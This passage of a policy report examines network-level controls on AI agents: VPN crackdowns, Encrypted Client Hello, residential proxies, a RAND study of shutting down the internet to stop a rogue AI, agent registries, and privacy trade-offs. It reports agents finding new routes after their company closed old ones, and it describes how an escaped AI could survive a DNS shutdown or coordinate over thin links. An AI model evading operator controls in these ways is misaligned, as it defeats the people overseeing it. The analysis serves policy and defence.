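Enforcement now seems to focus more on individual users. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* (2026) relies on leaked or reported documents to describe a campaign that several government departments began in April 2026. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another server, which hides the final destination from a censor. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026) reports that since September, universities, hospitals and government offices have warned people against getting past the firewall and bought equipment that links online activity to real names.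 The outlet's weekly review, *【CDT周报】第292期*, describes what it sees as a gradual shift from blocking traffic to investigating and catching users.

### Why filtering people is different from filtering agents

Filtering combined with punishment appears to have worked fairly well on people. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) draws on leaked Geedge reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang from January to July 2023. Only about 4% of the traffic crossing the region's borders went to or came from other countries. Batke and Edelson estimate that at least 100,000 people a day, or 0.4% of the population, used VPNs to reach banned foreign services, and that the true share was a low single-digit percentage.

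Xinjiang is the most heavily surveilled part of China, and the reports covered only two of its three main internet providers. Even so, Batke and Edelson think the share in China as a whole is probably still below 10%. They attribute this to blocking, fear of punishment and good domestic alternatives to foreign apps. When WhatsApp somehow became easier to reach for a few weeks in mid-2023, its user numbers in Xinjiang grew by several orders of magnitude.

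This makes the firewall weak evidence that filtering alone would stop agents from communicating. The threat of punishment may influence an agent's owner, but there is no clear reason to expect it to influence the agent. OpenAI's agents kept finding new routes after the company closed old ones. It might be more useful to give agents a message channel that their operators can read, since they would then have less need to improvise another.

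### What outside observers are losing

Internet providers and states are also losing some of the information that filtering relies on. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a new standard, hides the name of the site a client is contacting. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.1 million of the 13.4 million domains checked in February 2025, or 8.2%, supported ECH. Cloudflare served 99.99% of the domains that supported it.

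Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made an ECH connection on a given day. Other major browsers also support ECH, and Feisty Duck's *ECH Is Done But Can We Make It Work* reports that version 4.0 of OpenSSL, the encryption software on most web servers, does too. ECH should therefore spread to more servers beyond Cloudflare's, though probably slowly. These figures are for websites and browsers, so the share of agents' connections that use ECH may be quite different.

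The protection still has gaps. Hajda and colleagues examined 150,778 domains with an automated browser and found 5,207 cases in which the main site used ECH but a related address, such as one that supplied its images, revealed the name.

States can also respond by blocking more broadly. More than a million domains on Cloudflare share one public name for ECH connections, so an observer can't tell them apart but can block them all together, as Russia does. China and Iran seem to interfere with encrypted name lookups instead, probably because this disrupts less ordinary traffic. Blocking every connection that appears to use ECH would be even more disruptive, because browsers add a dummy version of it to connections that don't use it.

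Internet providers with a legal duty to block a site face a similar choice. Campling and colleagues expect some to block by address if ECH hides the site's name from them, which would also block any other site at the same address. Hosting companies such as Cloudflare can still see the name, because they need to know which site a visitor wants in order to deliver it.

Residential proxies route an agent's traffic through ordinary household internet connections, so it appears to come from the household's address instead of the agent's. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern mostly used connections of this kind. Some households may not realise what they have agreed to. Risky Bulletin reports that researchers linked Peer2Profit, an app that promises passive income, to the systems behind one such proxy service. Blocking a household's address to stop an agent may also cut off the people who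 live there.

An AI company can withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded and can run on private hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need to focus on where people run them, and controls on training would matter less. An internet provider could still see a privately run agent's connections to websites, but if two agents shared a machine or an office network, their messages to each other might never reach the internet.

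### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers much more drastic measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. The scenario is an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. The study assesses three options: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI tools to compete with the rogue AI or remove it.

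Shutting down the internet is the only network-level control of the three. A shutdown could target the system that routes traffic between networks, the system that translates names into addresses, or the physical links.

| Target | What a shutdown would require | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Control of nearly all the largest backbone companies at once | Many are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes |
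| Names | Control of all 12 organisations that run the root name servers | Stored copies would keep working for a while, and software can use numerical addresses directly |
| Physical links | Thousands of people disconnecting equipment at hundreds of sites | There are over 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites |

Vermeer considers the name system the easier of the first two targets, since nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States and the rest in allied countries. But people rely on names far more than software does. Without the system, most human users would have trouble within about a day, while an AI with a list of addresses could carry on.

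Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, while hospitals, banks, power companies and emergency services dealt with the disruption. The other two options have problems at least as serious. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 nuclear explosions, which other nuclear powers could mistake for an attack. The AI tools are still speculative and could themselves escape control.

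Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and try to prevent one. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to a data centre, but considers them probably critical to an overall strategy. They would be far more proportionate for most incidents like those of 2026.

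A partial shutdown would be particularly bad at preventing coordination. It would mainly remove the fastest connections, which an AI would need to copy itself quickly because a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A message to another agent may need only a few hundred bytes and could travel over almost any remaining link.

### Finding out whose agent it is

A government has to know who owns an agent before it can ask the owner to stop it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response.

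A register of agents could help by letting websites and cloud providers look up whom to contact about an agent. Owners would list their agents and the keys used to sign the agents' requests. Cloudflare has proposed a format for such registers, but taking part is voluntary.

A government could make registration compulsory. This would help with law-abiding companies but do little about criminals, foreign operators outside the government's reach, or agents that had escaped their owners' control. To block their agents and the escaped ones, websites and networks would have to recognise unregistered agents, which is the same problem that unsigned agents pose.

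### Privacy, free expression and power

The case for wider controls is strongest when an agent's owner doesn't notice a problem or doesn't care. A website affected by the agents can't stop them at their source, but a cloud provider or AI company may be able to once it knows about them. Criminals who run agents on purpose are even less likely than these owners to stop when a website complains.

Finding a few agents on a public network raises a privacy objection because it means examining everyone's traffic. China's firewall had to check the first packet of a connection before deciding whether to exempt it. Records of agent use can also reveal personal information, and Zhang and colleagues used them to guess people's occupations.

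Campling and colleagues reply that hiding more information can reduce privacy, because a school or company that can't read site names may decrypt all its users' traffic instead of only the suspicious part. Some organisations can't stop monitoring, such as financial firms that have to keep complete records of their communications to reduce insider trading. The argument is reasonable for networks whose owners can install a decrypting gateway, but much weaker for internet providers, which ordinarily can't decrypt their customers' traffic. Controls at cloud providers would be less intrusive, since they could target rented machines and leave household connections alone.

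Controls on agents could also restrict people's speech. Someone may use an agent to publish an article, or to read news their government has banned. From outside, a VPN connection can look the same whether a person or an agent opened it, so a filter that blocks agents may well block people too. The surge in WhatsApp use in Xinjiang suggests that a filter can suppress a lot of communication without anyone being able to measure it.

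A website can block automated posting without restricting reading, because it can see which of the two each visitor is trying to do. An internet provider usually can't see this on an encrypted site, so to block posting it would have to block reading too.

One objection to such controls is that a government could later use the same equipment against journalists or political opponents. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* reports that Geedge's Tiangou gateway can scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic when the main telecom companies install it. Related software lets security agencies search for VPN users and create new blocking rules from the results. Geedge has run pilots or installed systems in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan.

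Supporters of controls can answer that cloud providers and content-delivery networks can already disconnect their customers. Disconnecting dangerous agents would require no new surveillance equipment, and the law could require evidence, time limits and a right of appeal. These safeguards could work well where courts are independent of both the government and the companies. They offer much less protection against a national filter, because the government that runs it may also be able to change the rules.
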